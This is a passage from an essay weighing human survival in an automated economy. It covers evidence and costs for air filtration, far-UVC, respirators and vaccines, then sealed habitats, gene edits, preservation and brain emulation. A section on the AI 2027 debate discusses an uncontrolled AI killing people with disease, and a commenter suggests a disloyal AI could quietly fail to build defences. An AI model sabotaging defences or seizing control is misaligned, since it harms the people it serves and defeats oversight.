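He rounded this to "perhaps 10-20x" and concluded that no existing airborne disease, even measles, could keep spreading. If measles has a basic reproduction number of 12, its *R* would fall to 0.67 and it would die out, but if the number is 18, *R* would fall to exactly 1, leaving no margin.

The usual range for the basic reproduction number of measles, 12 to 18, may be too high for most places. Fu, Sbarra and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings*, fitted a model of measles to 172 blood surveys from 57 countries. Their central estimate was below 12 for 75% of the surveys and above 18 for 12%. The lower estimates support Buterin's case, but some are very uncertain. Estimates also differed widely, even within the same country, so a defence that only just works on average would fail in the places where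 measles spreads fastest.

### Partial adoption and overlap

Buterin's factors apply fully only if everyone uses every defence. The table shows what happens if the same share of people and buildings adopts each defence, and those without it are spread evenly through the population.

| Adoption | Total reduction | Measles, starting at 12 | Measles, starting at 18 | A disease starting at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
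| 100% | 18-fold | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 7-fold | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 3-fold | 4.2 | 6.3 | 1.0 |

Measles would start spreading again if a tenth of the population lacked the defences. The last column is more encouraging. The first strain of COVID-19 had a basic reproduction number of about 3, and it would hardly have spread if half the population had adopted all three defences. But the people without defences are seldom distributed evenly. If rich countries bought all the defences and poor countries bought none, the disease would spread in the poor countries as fast as ever.

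Defences can also overlap. Suppose that 20 of every 100 infections happen at home and 80 in public buildings. Cleaner air in those buildings prevents 75 infections, a fourfold cut. Sending infected people home prevents 67, a threefold cut. Both together would still leave about 21 infections, because neither prevents the 20 at home. The combined cut would be less than fivefold, rather than the twelvefold cut found by multiplying the two. Stronger immunity would raise it to about sevenfold, but measles would still spread.

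### Does cleaner air work?

Buildings can remove germs by bringing in outdoor air, filtering the air or shining ultraviolet light through it. Two research and advocacy organisations, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities, estimated that doing all this well in every public building in the United States would cut the spread of respiratory disease by 30 to 75% (1.4-fold to 4-fold), with a middle estimate of 52.5% (2.1-fold). Buterin's fourfold figure is therefore the most optimistic end of their range. With the middle estimate, his three defences together would cut spread about 9.5-fold, and measles would spread with an *R* of 1.3 to 1.9.

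The trials suggest a smaller effect. The largest, *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 91 English care homes to get portable filters or carry on as usual. Residents with filters in their bedrooms and common rooms had 8% fewer respiratory infections, but the true effect could have been anything from a 36% fall to a 33% rise.

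The filters may have been too weak. The bedroom filters cleaned only 60 cubic metres of air an hour, to keep the noise down. In a bedroom of 15 square metres, that is less than two air changes an hour, while American hospital standards call for 8 to 12. Hay and colleagues doubted that residents would have accepted more noise and colder air. They also suggested that residents might catch most of their infections through touch or at close range, where a filter across the room does little.

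Other trials of filters have been smaller or less direct. In *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care*, 25% of residents fell ill with filters in their rooms and 34% without them, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools* estimates a 27% lower risk of infection, though the result is also consistent with a small increase. *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, which covers 200 classrooms, reports no overall reduction in the amount of virus.

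Ultraviolet light damages germs' genetic material. Conventional lamps can also harm skin and eyes, so installers put them inside ducts or aim them above people's heads. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested enclosed and wall-mounted devices in the common areas of four Australian care homes, switching them on and off in six-week periods for more than two years. The infection rate was 9% lower with the devices on, but this could have been due to chance. An analysis they had not originally planned found 12% fewer infections a week, which was statistically significant.

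*Far-UVC* is ultraviolet light of a shorter wavelength that appears to be safe to shine directly on people. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* describes a laboratory test in which far-UVC removed 98.4% of airborne bacteria, equivalent to changing all the air 184 times an hour. Staff of a non-profit that promotes the technology wrote the article, and they admit that convincing evidence from real buildings is missing.

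Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, compared two Danish care homes that had far-UVC lamps with ten that didn't. The home with lamps only in its common rooms had 88% fewer infections needing hospital treatment. The home that also had lamps in its bedrooms had only 31% fewer, which could have been chance. Extra lamps are unlikely to make things worse, so something else probably explains much of the difference between the two homes. For instance, staff at the first home cleaned its common rooms every day. The researchers didn't assign the homes at random, their listed affiliations include the lamps' manufacturer, and they call the result preliminary.

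Better evidence may come from randomised trials. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes plans for a trial of far-UVC in Canadian care homes, and *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a trial of ultraviolet devices in French nursing homes.

All these trials cleaned only some of the air people breathed, and staff and visitors kept bringing in new germs, so they can't rule out a much larger benefit from cleaning the air nearly everywhere. But no randomised trial has come close to a fourfold cut, and most results are closer to 1.1- or 1.4-fold. If cleaner air achieved only a 1.2-fold cut, Buterin's total would fall from 18 to about 5.

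### Respirators, early warning and vaccines

A reusable respirator, a rubber mask with replaceable filters, costs about $30 and can last for years. American workplace safety regulators assume that a well-fitting one cuts the airborne particles its wearer inhales tenfold. No large trial has tested these respirators on the general public, who would take them off to eat and sleep. The best-known trial of ordinary masks took place in rural Bangladesh, where Abaluck and colleagues persuaded about three in ten villagers to start wearing them properly. Confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. That result came from a modest increase in the use of simple masks, so it is weak evidence of how well good respirators would work in a much deadlier pandemic, when people would have more reason to wear them.

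Early warning can come from monitoring sewage, which can alert a whole city, or from testing individuals, so that infected people know to stay at home. Buterin's threefold cut depends on individuals learning within hours that they are infected, which would require cheap automatic tests that don't yet exist. The closest real example is from Slovakia, which tested most of its population in late 2020 and quarantined everyone who tested positive, along with their households. Infections fell by more than half within a week in the areas that had two rounds of tests, but other restrictions were in force too. Testing individuals also relies on people isolating when told to, and in British surveys during the pandemic, fewer than half of people with symptoms said they had fully isolated.

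Quarantine could be much easier in an automated economy. Many people have broken quarantine because they needed to work, and governments have hesitated to close businesses that employed millions. If machines did the work and delivered the food, a human-centered owner could ask everyone to stay at home for a month without losing much output.

The American sewage-monitoring system recently cost about $125 million a year, or less than 40 cents per person. It mostly looks for known germs. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal new ones, but would cost more. Sewage monitoring is hard to test in a randomised trial, but it gave London a useful warning in 2022. Laboratories found poliovirus in the sewage, and health officials offered children extra vaccinations before anyone there was paralysed. If infections double every three days, ten days of extra warning lets the response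 begin when about a tenth as many people are infected.

Vaccines have by far the best trial evidence. In a trial of more than 40,000 people, the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine prevented 95% of COVID-19 cases with symptoms. It first received government approval about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to cut that time to 100 days and asked for $3.5 billion over five years to work towards that goal.

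Even weak defences could make a 100-day vaccine much more useful. Suppose that each round of infections takes five days, so 20 rounds pass before the vaccine is ready. If *R* is 3, one case would lead to 3.5 billion new infections in the last round, assuming the spread didn't slow as fewer people were left to infect. If other defences halved *R* to 1.5, the last round would have about 3,300. Defences too weak to stop measles might still hold off a new disease until people could be vaccinated.

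### The bill, compared with COVID-19

The estimates for the United States assume a population of 340 million, with one respirator and two vaccine doses per person. Each dose is priced at about $20, which is what the government first paid for COVID-19 vaccine.

| Defence | Cost per person | Cost for the United States | Best trial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators | $30 | $10 billion | None for the public; small benefit from simple masks |
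| Cleaner air in public buildings | $350–1,200 | $120–420 billion | Small or uncertain benefit |
| Sewage monitoring | Under $1 a year, more with full sequencing | $125 million a year, more with full sequencing | None |
| Vaccines | $40 in each pandemic | $14 billion in each pandemic | Large benefit |

Nearly all the cost is for cleaner air. The $120–420 billion estimate comes from 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities and includes filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps. Installing far-UVC lamps in homes could add a lot to the cost. One of the Danish care homes needed 96 lamps for 89 residents, and each lamp costs from several hundred dollars to more than a thousand.

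The costs in the table total about $145–445 billion, or 0.5 to 1.4% of one year's American output. Hay and colleagues put the price of a portable filter at £240, plus £89 a year for electricity and replacement parts. If the national programme had similar running costs, they would add 0.1 to 0.5% of output a year. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A reader of the air-quality report put the yearly cost of ultraviolet light at about seven times the report's figure for the same amount of clean air, partly because many tests use coronaviruses, which ultraviolet light kills unusually easily.

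COVID-19 cost far more than any of these protections would. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion, about half of it in lost output and the rest in death and illness. The International Monetary Fund later put the world's lost output at nearly $14 trillion through 2024. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021.

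The whole American programme would therefore cost less than 3% of Cutler and Summers' estimate of what COVID-19 cost the country. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities valued a 1% reduction in the risk of another such pandemic at $100 billion. By that measure, cleaner air would be worth buying if it cut the risk by 1.2 to 4.2%. A reduction of that size seems plausible even given the disappointing trial results.

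A growth maximizer in a machine economy would have no commercial reason to prevent pandemics. Most of COVID-19's lost output came from people being unable to work, shop or travel, and a machine economy doesn't need them to. Only owners who cared about people would pay for protection. Like other defences for a fixed number of buildings, this protection would cost a smaller share of output as industry grew. A germ may cost an attacker far less than the protection costs defenders, but defenders don't need to buy a new filter for each new germ.

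### If immunity does not help

In December 2024, Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* about *mirror bacteria*. Many molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each. In mirror bacteria, every such molecule would be reversed. Nobody can make mirror bacteria today, and the scientists thought that ability was at least a decade away.

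Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of the usual ones. Adamala and colleagues thought that such bacteria could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and that natural predators might not keep their numbers down. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to support work towards them. Some biologists think that mirror bacteria would grow too poorly to be dangerous, but it would be reckless to test this by making them.

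Immune boosters and vaccines might do very little against mirror bacteria. Physical defences should still work, because filters catch particles by size, and heat, bleach and ultraviolet light damage mirror molecules as well as ordinary ones. But the reproduction number only measures spread from person to person, and bacteria that lived in soil and water could keep infecting people even if no patient infected anyone else. People would then need clean air, clean water and protected crops for as long as the bacteria survived, perhaps permanently, and might have to spend long periods in closed shelters. Nobody has a good estimate of what that would cost. A ban on making mirror bacteria would be far cheaper, as long as everyone obeyed it.

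Buterin acknowledged that his arguments about disease don't cover mirror life. He thought mirror life could not give an attacker a sudden, complete victory, and that the way to defend against it was clearer. That may be too optimistic about farms and forests, which are much harder to enclose than buildings.

### Would anyone build the defences in time?

Buterin was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which an AI that nobody controls industrializes the planet and then kills nearly everyone with disease. His reply, that rival AIs could equip buildings against disease just as quickly, depended on three preconditions:

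- Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control them all.
- The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone else's defences and switch them off at once.
- It must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He thought the first could go either way, depending on what governments choose in the next few years. He was more hopeful about hacking, because developers with good AI could find the flaws in critical software before releasing it. To resist persuasion, he wanted people, or at least the politicians and officials who make the main decisions, to have AI assistants that are loyal to them.

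Kokotajlo (2025), who reposted the essay for discussion in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepted that a rival company with a friendly AI could prepare quickly enough to stop any particular kind of attack, including disease. But he expected the leading companies to have merged with their rivals or crushed them by then, and he feared that defenders with AI six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson replied that six months should matter little if it takes years to install equipment throughout the world. Davidson's point is stronger if defenders start early, since the filters would already be running when an attacker with better AI struck.

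Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, said he had not read Buterin's essay but doubted the general idea that defensive AI stays ahead. He asked why, before chatbots began causing delusions, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them. He also pointed out that even COVID-19 had not led to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic. Recent policy supports this last point, as the American government in 2025 cancelled nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that arrived fastest in 2020.

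In the same discussion, Kokotajlo objected that people might never learn to build loyal AI. Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027* with him, answered that it mattered more whether people could learn to tell if an AI was loyal. Lifland's comment is not about disease, but another commenter, Abram Demski, connected the two problems by suggesting that a disloyal AI could quietly fail to produce whichever defence would stop it.

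Those worries about loyalty matter much less if every AI obeys its owner. Kokotajlo wrote that he would agree with Buterin about wearable devices that protect against infection if humanity had a superintelligent AI on its side to compete with the hostile ones. Yudkowsky's objection still applies, because an obedient AI will not install filters unless someone tells it to.

Kokotajlo also warned that surviving a disease is different from winning a war, since a country with perfect air filters could still face an army of robots. Buterin did not expect filters to win a war, but he argued that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI already in a strong position from attacking at all. The same risk should deter a growth maximizer too, if survivors could still damage its factories.

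## Could people live in sealed habitats instead?

If filters can keep germs out of a building, people might also shut out poisoned air and grow their food indoors. Human-centered owners would then have to protect only the air, water and crops inside the shelters. Engineers have kept small crews alive this way for months. Sheltering eight billion people this way would take several times the energy the world now uses, mostly to light crops, unless people could live on food from microbes.

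### What a shelter has to supply

*Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* (O'Sullivan, Kohl and colleagues, 2026) puts a person's oxygen needs at 0.84 kilograms a day. A person also breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide and needs a few litres of drinking water a day, along with about 100 watts of food energy. The habitat must also remove the heat from people and equipment.

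Carbon dioxide is the most urgent problem. In a sealed room with 50 cubic metres of air per person, it would reach 4% in less than four days, while the air was still about 16% oxygen. Safety authorities consider 4% carbon dioxide dangerous to life.

A shelter on Earth would be easier to supply with air and water than a spacecraft. Even smoky or germ-filled outdoor air would have nearly all its oxygen, so fans could draw it in through filters, and pumps could draw in and filter dirty water. Switzerland has enough shelter places for its whole population, and these shelters use filtered outdoor air. But they have only about one square metre of floor per person, have no food production, and are meant for stays of days or weeks. Some toxic gases pass through ordinary filters, so a shelter surrounded by them would have to recycle its own air.

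### Air and water on the space station

The International Space Station recovers 98% of its water, according to NASA. Dehumidifiers collect moisture from the crew's breath and sweat, and a still recovers water from urine. These systems used to recover 93 to 94%, and a newer device that dries the leftover brine raised the total to 98%.

Each crew member uses about a gallon (3.8 litres) of water a day. O'Sullivan and colleagues give cargo prices equivalent to $22,000 to $88,000 per kilogram, so shipping all of it from Earth would cost at least $84,000 per person per day. Replacing only the 2% lost in recycling costs at least $1,700.

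Oxygen is harder to recycle. The station uses electricity to split water into oxygen and hydrogen. From 2010, a reactor combined the hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make methane and more water. The reactor needed four molecules of hydrogen for each molecule of carbon dioxide, but splitting water yields only two for each molecule of oxygen, so it could recycle only about half of the crew's carbon dioxide. The reactor's catalyst later failed, and the station now vents the carbon dioxide into space. All the crew's food comes from Earth.

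### Why Biosphere 2 ran short of oxygen

Plants can both recycle air and produce food. A crop that supplies all of a person's food releases roughly as much oxygen as is used by the person and the microbes that rot the leftovers, because digestion and decay reverse photosynthesis. *Biologically-Based and Physiochemical Life Support and In Situ Resource Utilization for Exploration* describes a NASA test in the 1990s in which wheat supplied one person's oxygen for 15 days. The balance fails if something else absorbs the oxygen or carbon.

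Eight people tried living in a sealed habitat at Biosphere 2, a 1.27-hectare glass building in Arizona with a farm, a small rainforest and an artificial ocean. They moved in on 26 September 1991 and stayed for two years. Over the first 16 months, oxygen fell from about 21% of the air to about 14%. The crew became so tired that they struggled to climb stairs, and trucks had to bring in liquid oxygen.

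The builders had used too much rich soil. Microbes in it consumed oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and gave off carbon dioxide. Scientists expected this gas to build up to several percent of the air, but most of it was missing. They eventually found that the building's concrete had absorbed it to form limestone, trapping its oxygen where plants could not recover it.

Biosphere 2 had much less air than the Earth to absorb such mistakes. In *Atmospheric Dynamics and Bioregenerative Technologies in a Soil-Based Ecological Life Support System*, Nelson, Dempster and colleagues (1994) estimated that the building's soil held over 5,000 times as much carbon as its air, compared with about twice as much on Earth. Carbon dioxide stayed in the building's air for four days on average, versus about three years in the Earth's atmosphere.

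Biosphere 2's farm grew about 83% of the first crew's food, and the crew lost an average of 16% of their weight. Some ecologists concluded that even a facility this expensive couldn't support eight people for two years. Nelson and Dempster (1996), a crew member and the chief engineer, thought the project had ended with a viable life-support system. The ecologists were right about the first crew, but the oxygen loss during that stay looks like a fixable design mistake. After workers sealed the concrete, a second crew needed no extra oxygen and grew all its food, though it stayed for only six months.

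### A year in the Lunar Palace

China's Lunar Palace 1, in Beijing, is much smaller, with 500 cubic metres of air, and grows its crops under lamps. *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics and sustainable lunar exploration* says that its designers built on plans NASA had published and then abandoned, and that it supplied a crew of four with air, water and food for a year.

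Two crews of four took turns living in a sealed habitat during a 370-day trial that began in May 2017. The first crew stayed for 60 days, the second for 200, and the first then returned for 110, according to *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support experiment*. The crews grew more than 35 crops, including wheat, potatoes and strawberries. *Positive mood-related gut microbiota in a long-term closed environment* describes the system as airtight, with no exchange of material, but the crew changes must have let some material in and out.

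The plant rooms had about 30 square metres of floor per person, while Biosphere 2's farm had 250. Lamps and a controlled climate make the smaller area possible, but they need a lot of electricity.

### How much power a person's food would take

The 100 watts that a body uses is only the energy in the food. Good lamps turn about two thirds of their electricity into light that plants can use. In excellent conditions, a crop might store 6% of that light as plant matter, of which people can eat about half:

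100 watts ÷ (⅔ × 6% × ½) = 5,000 watts.

Most of the gap comes from photosynthesis, which wastes over nine tenths of the light. Field crops waste even more, but farmers don't have to pay for sunlight.

As a rough check, measurements by Nelson and colleagues imply that crops in Biosphere 2 received about 40 watts of usable light per square metre, averaged over the year. For 250 square metres per person, that is 10 kilowatts of light, and lamps would need 15 kilowatts of electricity to provide it. Pumps and cooling might add a third to either estimate.

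| What the power supplies | Per person | For eight billion people | Compared with today's world energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in the food itself | 100 watts | 0.8 terawatts | 4% |
| Microbes fed on hydrogen, optimistic estimate | 500 watts | 4 terawatts | 20% |
| Efficient crops under lamps, with cooling | 7 kilowatts | 56 terawatts | Nearly 3 times |
| Biosphere 2's farm under lamps, with cooling | 20 kilowatts | 160 terawatts | 8 times |

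*If Anyone Builds It* uses the first row when it says that 800 gigawatts would keep eight billion people alive. The essay argues that an AI that didn't care about people would refuse to spare even that much. Growing everyone's food under lamps would take 70 to 200 times as much power, which would give the AI more reason to refuse.

At three cents per kilowatt-hour, the 56 terawatts would cost about $15 trillion a year, or 13% of today's world output. Economic growth would make this easier to afford. If world energy use rose sixtyfold, the lamps would use about 5% of it. But if human-centered owners held only a tenth of that energy, feeding everyone would take nearly half of their share.

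### Food without sunlight

Some bacteria live on hydrogen instead of light. Solar Foods, a Finnish company, grows them in tanks with carbon dioxide and minerals, then dries them into a protein-rich powder. It opened a factory in 2024. If a fifth of the electricity used in the process ended up as food energy, feeding one person would take about 500 watts. The electricity to feed everyone would cost about 1% of today's world economic output.

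People couldn't live on this powder alone, because it is mostly protein and too much bacterial protein can cause gout. They would also need starch and fat. Chinese chemists made starch from carbon dioxide in 2021, but only in a laboratory, and Germany made margarine from coal during the Second World War. In 2022, a team led by Feng Jiao and Robert Jinkerson used electricity to turn carbon dioxide into acetate, a chemical found in vinegar, and grew yeast, algae and mushrooms on it in the dark.

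Nobody has fed people entirely on such foods for years at a time, so a careful owner would also keep some crops. If lamp-grown vegetables supplied a tenth of the calories, the diet would need a little over a kilowatt per person.

### What would a place cost?

Biosphere 2 cost $200 million according to Do the Math's *Biosphere Theatrics* (2025), a blog post, and $150 million according to the US Department of Energy's *Biosphere 2*. That is $19 million to $25 million for each of the eight residents, or $26,000 to $34,000 per person per day over their two years inside. This exaggerates the cost of survival, because most of the building held wild habitats, and its designers meant it to last about a century.

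Mass production could make shelters much cheaper. Many manufactured goods get about 20% cheaper each time the total number ever made doubles. Going from eight places to eight billion would take 30 doublings:

$25 million × 0.8³⁰ ≈ $31,000 per place.

Sheltering everyone would then cost about $250 trillion, a little over two years of today's world output. But if each doubling cut the price by only 10%, a place for one person would still cost about $1 million, and the total would be 75 years of output. Buildings have mostly not become cheaper the way solar panels have, so 10% may be closer to the truth, unless robots do the building. If world output doubled six times, the total would be about 3% of one year's output in the first case and a little over one year's output in the second.

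Sheltering a smaller group is affordable now, though someone would have to choose who gets a place. At $1 million each, places for a million people would cost $1 trillion, which is less than 1% of one year's world output. About seven large nuclear reactors could power their lamps.

For a disaster that lasts a year or two, storing food would be much cheaper than growing it. A year's grain for one person weighs roughly 220 kilograms and costs perhaps $100.

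### How a shelter could fail

No sealed habitat has been independent of the outside world. Biosphere 2 drew an average of 700 kilowatts, or nearly 90 per person, from generators outside the glass, according to *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon*. Much of it went to cooling. The space station needs eight or nine cargo deliveries a year. Brown and Smith, in *Integrated ECLSS Ground Testbed Development and Status for 2025*, call the reliability of life-support equipment, and the weight of the spare parts it needs, one of the largest risks for missions far from Earth.

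A network of shelters could share spare parts and take in one another's residents. Automated factories could presumably make the parts, and robots could do the repairs. But shelters with the same pumps and software could fail at the same time. If a fan stopped in a full Swiss shelter with 2.5 cubic metres of air per person, carbon dioxide would reach a dangerous level in about four hours.

Sealed buildings are also easy to break into. In April 1994, two members of Biosphere 2's first crew, who distrusted its new managers, opened five doors, broke the seals and smashed some glass (The New York Times, 2019). Within minutes, outdoor air replaced about a tenth of the air inside. The second crew was in no danger because the outdoor air was safe to breathe, but the break-in might have killed them if that air had been poisonous.

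An attacker could easily find a shelter that grew its own crops. One that used lamps to grow food for 10,000 people would give off about 70 megawatts of heat, which satellites could detect. The attacker could cut the power lines without touching the walls. Burying the shelters and giving each its own reactor would make them harder to attack but more expensive. Larger shelters would be cheaper per person, but destroying one could kill more people.

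Shelters therefore protect people better from environmental damage that is a by-product of economic activity than from war, though a polluter might want the land or electricity the shelters use. Shelters could also help deter a war by leaving more survivors to strike back.

### Would survival in shelters count as losing?

Under the strategy-stealing assumption, sheltered people might not have lost anything decisive. If they still controlled most of the world's industry, they could win the competition from indoors and then spend centuries cleaning up outside. An owner who expected the danger to pass might reasonably accept living in a shelter.

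But many people would regard permanent life indoors as a defeat, even if nobody died. They would lose the sea, the forests, most other species and the places their families came from, some of them forever. Their children might never go outside. The Biosphere 2 crew were volunteers who knew when they could leave, and they still split into two hostile factions within the first year. A human-centered owner has to keep people well, and most people probably would not be well in a shelter they could never leave.

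Residents would also lose much of their freedom, since whoever controlled the air supply could threaten to turn it off. They could not safely leave, and in an automated economy they could not strike either. Even an owner who meant well at first might change its mind or sell the shelter to someone who cared less about them.

Good shelters could also weaken protection of the environment outside them, because owners and politicians whose families had reserved places might agree to pollution limits too weak to keep everyone else safe.

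## Could people become less fragile?

Instead of sheltering people, human-centered owners could try to change them so that they need less protection. Vaccines and other mild changes already work, but each deals with only a small part of one need. *Whole brain emulation*, running a particular person's mind on a computer by copying the working structure of their brain, would remove every biological need. Nobody has managed it even for a worm, and many people would not count it as survival.

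| Change | What people would no longer need | What they would still need | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and drugs | Protection from particular germs | Everything else | In wide use |
| Edited genes | Protection from a few more germs, perhaps some radiation | Air, water, food, tolerable heat | A few treatments for disease |
| Artificial organs | Some healthy organs | Oxygen, water, food, and now electricity | Patients live on them for months or years |
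| Preservation | Everything, while in storage | A cold vault and someone to revive them | Works for embryos, not adults |
| Whole brain emulation | Air, water, food and protection from germs | Electricity, chips and cooling | Partial models of a fly |

### Vaccines, drugs and edited genes

Medicine has made people less fragile mainly by protecting them against infection, usually one germ at a time. In an African trial, none of the 2,134 young women who received lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, caught HIV, but the drug does not protect against influenza. Broader protection may be possible. In early 2026, Bali Pulendran's group at Stanford reported a nasal vaccine that protected mice against several unrelated viruses and bacteria for about three months.

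Buterin went much further in *My response to AI 2027*. He imagined microscopic air filters inside the nose and lungs, which he called science fiction, and a wearable device that could make and inject a treatment for any new infection or poison. He thought a world that had cured ageing would probably have such a device. Its wearers would still need food, water and tolerable temperatures.

Editing a gene can block a virus by changing the protein the virus uses to enter cells. In 2025 American regulators approved pigs with such an edit, which protects them from a common and costly virus. The first approved treatment based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle cell disease, has a list price of $2.2 million per patient and requires chemotherapy. At that price, one edit for everyone would cost about 150 years of today's world output. Mass production would surely make it cheaper, but nobody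 can yet put a new gene into most of an adult's cells. Editing embryos would reach every cell but protect only people who haven't been born.

The best-known attempt to toughen human cells uses Dsup, a protein from tardigrades, which are microscopic animals that survive enormous doses of radiation. Dsup attaches to DNA and shields it. In 2016, Takuma Hashimoto and colleagues in Japan put the Dsup gene into human kidney cells in a dish. X-rays then did about 40% less damage to the cells' DNA, and more of the cells went on multiplying. In 2025, an American team injected mice with genetic instructions for making Dsup and roughly halved the DNA breaks that radiation caused near the injection. But Dsup may not suit every type of cell, since in a 2023 experiment it increased DNA damage in neurons.

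A dose of about 4 gray, the standard unit of absorbed radiation, kills roughly half of people who get no treatment. If Dsup could protect a whole body as well as it protected the kidney cells, the equivalent dose would be:

4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 6.7 gray.

That might save someone at the edge of a cloud of fallout. It would not help at all with smoke, hunger or heat.

The need to stay cool may be the hardest to edit away. Birds have a body temperature of about 41°C. A person redesigned to run that hot would have warmer skin, which might raise the highest wet-bulb temperature they could survive by around 4°C. Nobody knows how to do this, because it would mean changing a large number of proteins that work best at 37°C. Once waste heat had warmed the Earth by 4°C, the added tolerance would offset less than one further doubling of industry's energy use.

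### Artificial organs

An artificial organ usually replaces one need with another. Hospitals can keep people with failed lungs alive for months by pumping their blood through a machine that adds oxygen. The patient no longer has to breathe, so smoke in the room matters less, but the machine needs a supply of oxygen and electricity. A kidney machine also needs purified water, typically about 120 litres for a four-hour session. Most patients have three sessions a week, so they depend on about 360 litres a week, compared with the 20 or so that a healthy person drinks.

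The extreme version would keep a living brain and replace the rest of the body. The brain uses about a fifth of a resting person's energy, so food and oxygen needs would fall by roughly four fifths. In 2019, Nenad Sestan's group at Yale restored circulation and some cell activity in the brains of pigs that had died four hours earlier, but saw no sign of awareness. Even if someone kept a human brain conscious this way, it would die within minutes without oxygen.

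### Storing people until it is safe

Christiano thought owners could probably store people safely and revive them after the competition, though he also thought people wouldn't like this and it probably wouldn't be necessary. Owners would have to defend a few vaults instead of the whole atmosphere. As with shelters, people would not have to lose influence. If their AI gathered resources while they were in storage, they could wake up decades later with their share of the world intact.

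This depends on revival, which is possible only for very small living things. In July 2025 an American woman gave birth to a boy from an embryo frozen more than 30 years earlier. A team in Minnesota has stored rat kidneys at very low temperatures for up to 100 days, then warmed and transplanted them successfully. Nobody has revived an adult mammal from temperatures low enough to store it for years. Large organs are difficult because ice and uneven warming tear them apart.

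In another method, which does not aim to revive the original tissue, technicians pump a fixative through the brain to lock its molecules in place, then cool it. In 2018 this method won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation, an advocacy group, for preserving a pig's brain well enough for an electron microscope to show its connections. The process would kill a living person, so the most plausible way to bring someone back is to build an emulation from the preserved brain. In a survey of 312 neuroscientists that Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published in 2025, the median estimate of the chance that this could work was about 40%.

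For someone who is about to die, even a small chance of revival is better than none. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* adds that society loses the knowledge and experience of the 155,000 people who die every day. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI*, an online essay, describes the hope that future doctors could cure stored people's diseases and repair their ageing. But a healthy person who accepted storage today would give up an ordinary life for a less than even chance of another. Storage makes sense for them only if the air outside is about to become deadly, or once doctors have revived many other people.

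Stored people also can't notice or object when something goes wrong. In the 1970s, nine bodies thawed in a vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, California, after the man in charge ran out of money to keep them frozen. A faithful AI would be a better guard, as long as its owner still wanted the people back. An owner who had competed successfully without them for 50 years might keep postponing their revival.

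### How brain emulation would work

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a roadmap, based on a workshop at Oxford, that starts with scanning. Technicians would preserve a brain with chemicals, slice it and photograph the slices under a microscope, which destroys the original brain. Most of the workshop's participants thought the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. A human brain contains about a billion trillion blocks of that size.

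Software would then line up the images of the slices, trace every neuron, find the *synapses* (the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another), and identify each neuron's type. It would also have to estimate each synapse's strength from its appearance alone. The result would be a database of the brain's parts and connections.

A computer would run the emulation by repeatedly calculating how each neuron responds to the signals reaching it. The emulation would also need either a simulated body and surroundings or a robotic body, because a brain with no senses would not behave normally.

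Researchers would have to check each of these steps. They could, for example, train an animal before scanning it and see whether the emulation remembered its training. Sandberg and Bostrom expected researchers to begin with worms, snails or insects and work up through mice and larger mammals before trying a person.

They argued that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, as long as they had an accurate list of its parts and the rules those parts follow. This is possible in practice only if there is some level of detail below which the brain's finer events stop mattering. A program can imitate an old computer without tracking its electrons, for instance, because the computer's logic does not depend on any single electron. Most participants guessed that for brains this level lies somewhere between the firing of whole neurons and the concentrations of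 chemicals inside them. Two thought researchers might have to model individual groups of proteins.

### How far researchers have got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed progress since the roadmap. Researchers have finished *connectomes*, or complete maps of neurons and synapses, for the brains of adult fruit flies of both sexes, but only for tiny samples of mammal brains.

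| Brain | Neurons | Share imaged in synaptic detail | Most relevant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% | Part of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% | All neurons, with guessed wiring |

The mouse sample is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked only about 1,700 of its long output fibres by hand. The human sample is about the same size, and its data take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Data for a whole human brain would take up more than a million times as much space.

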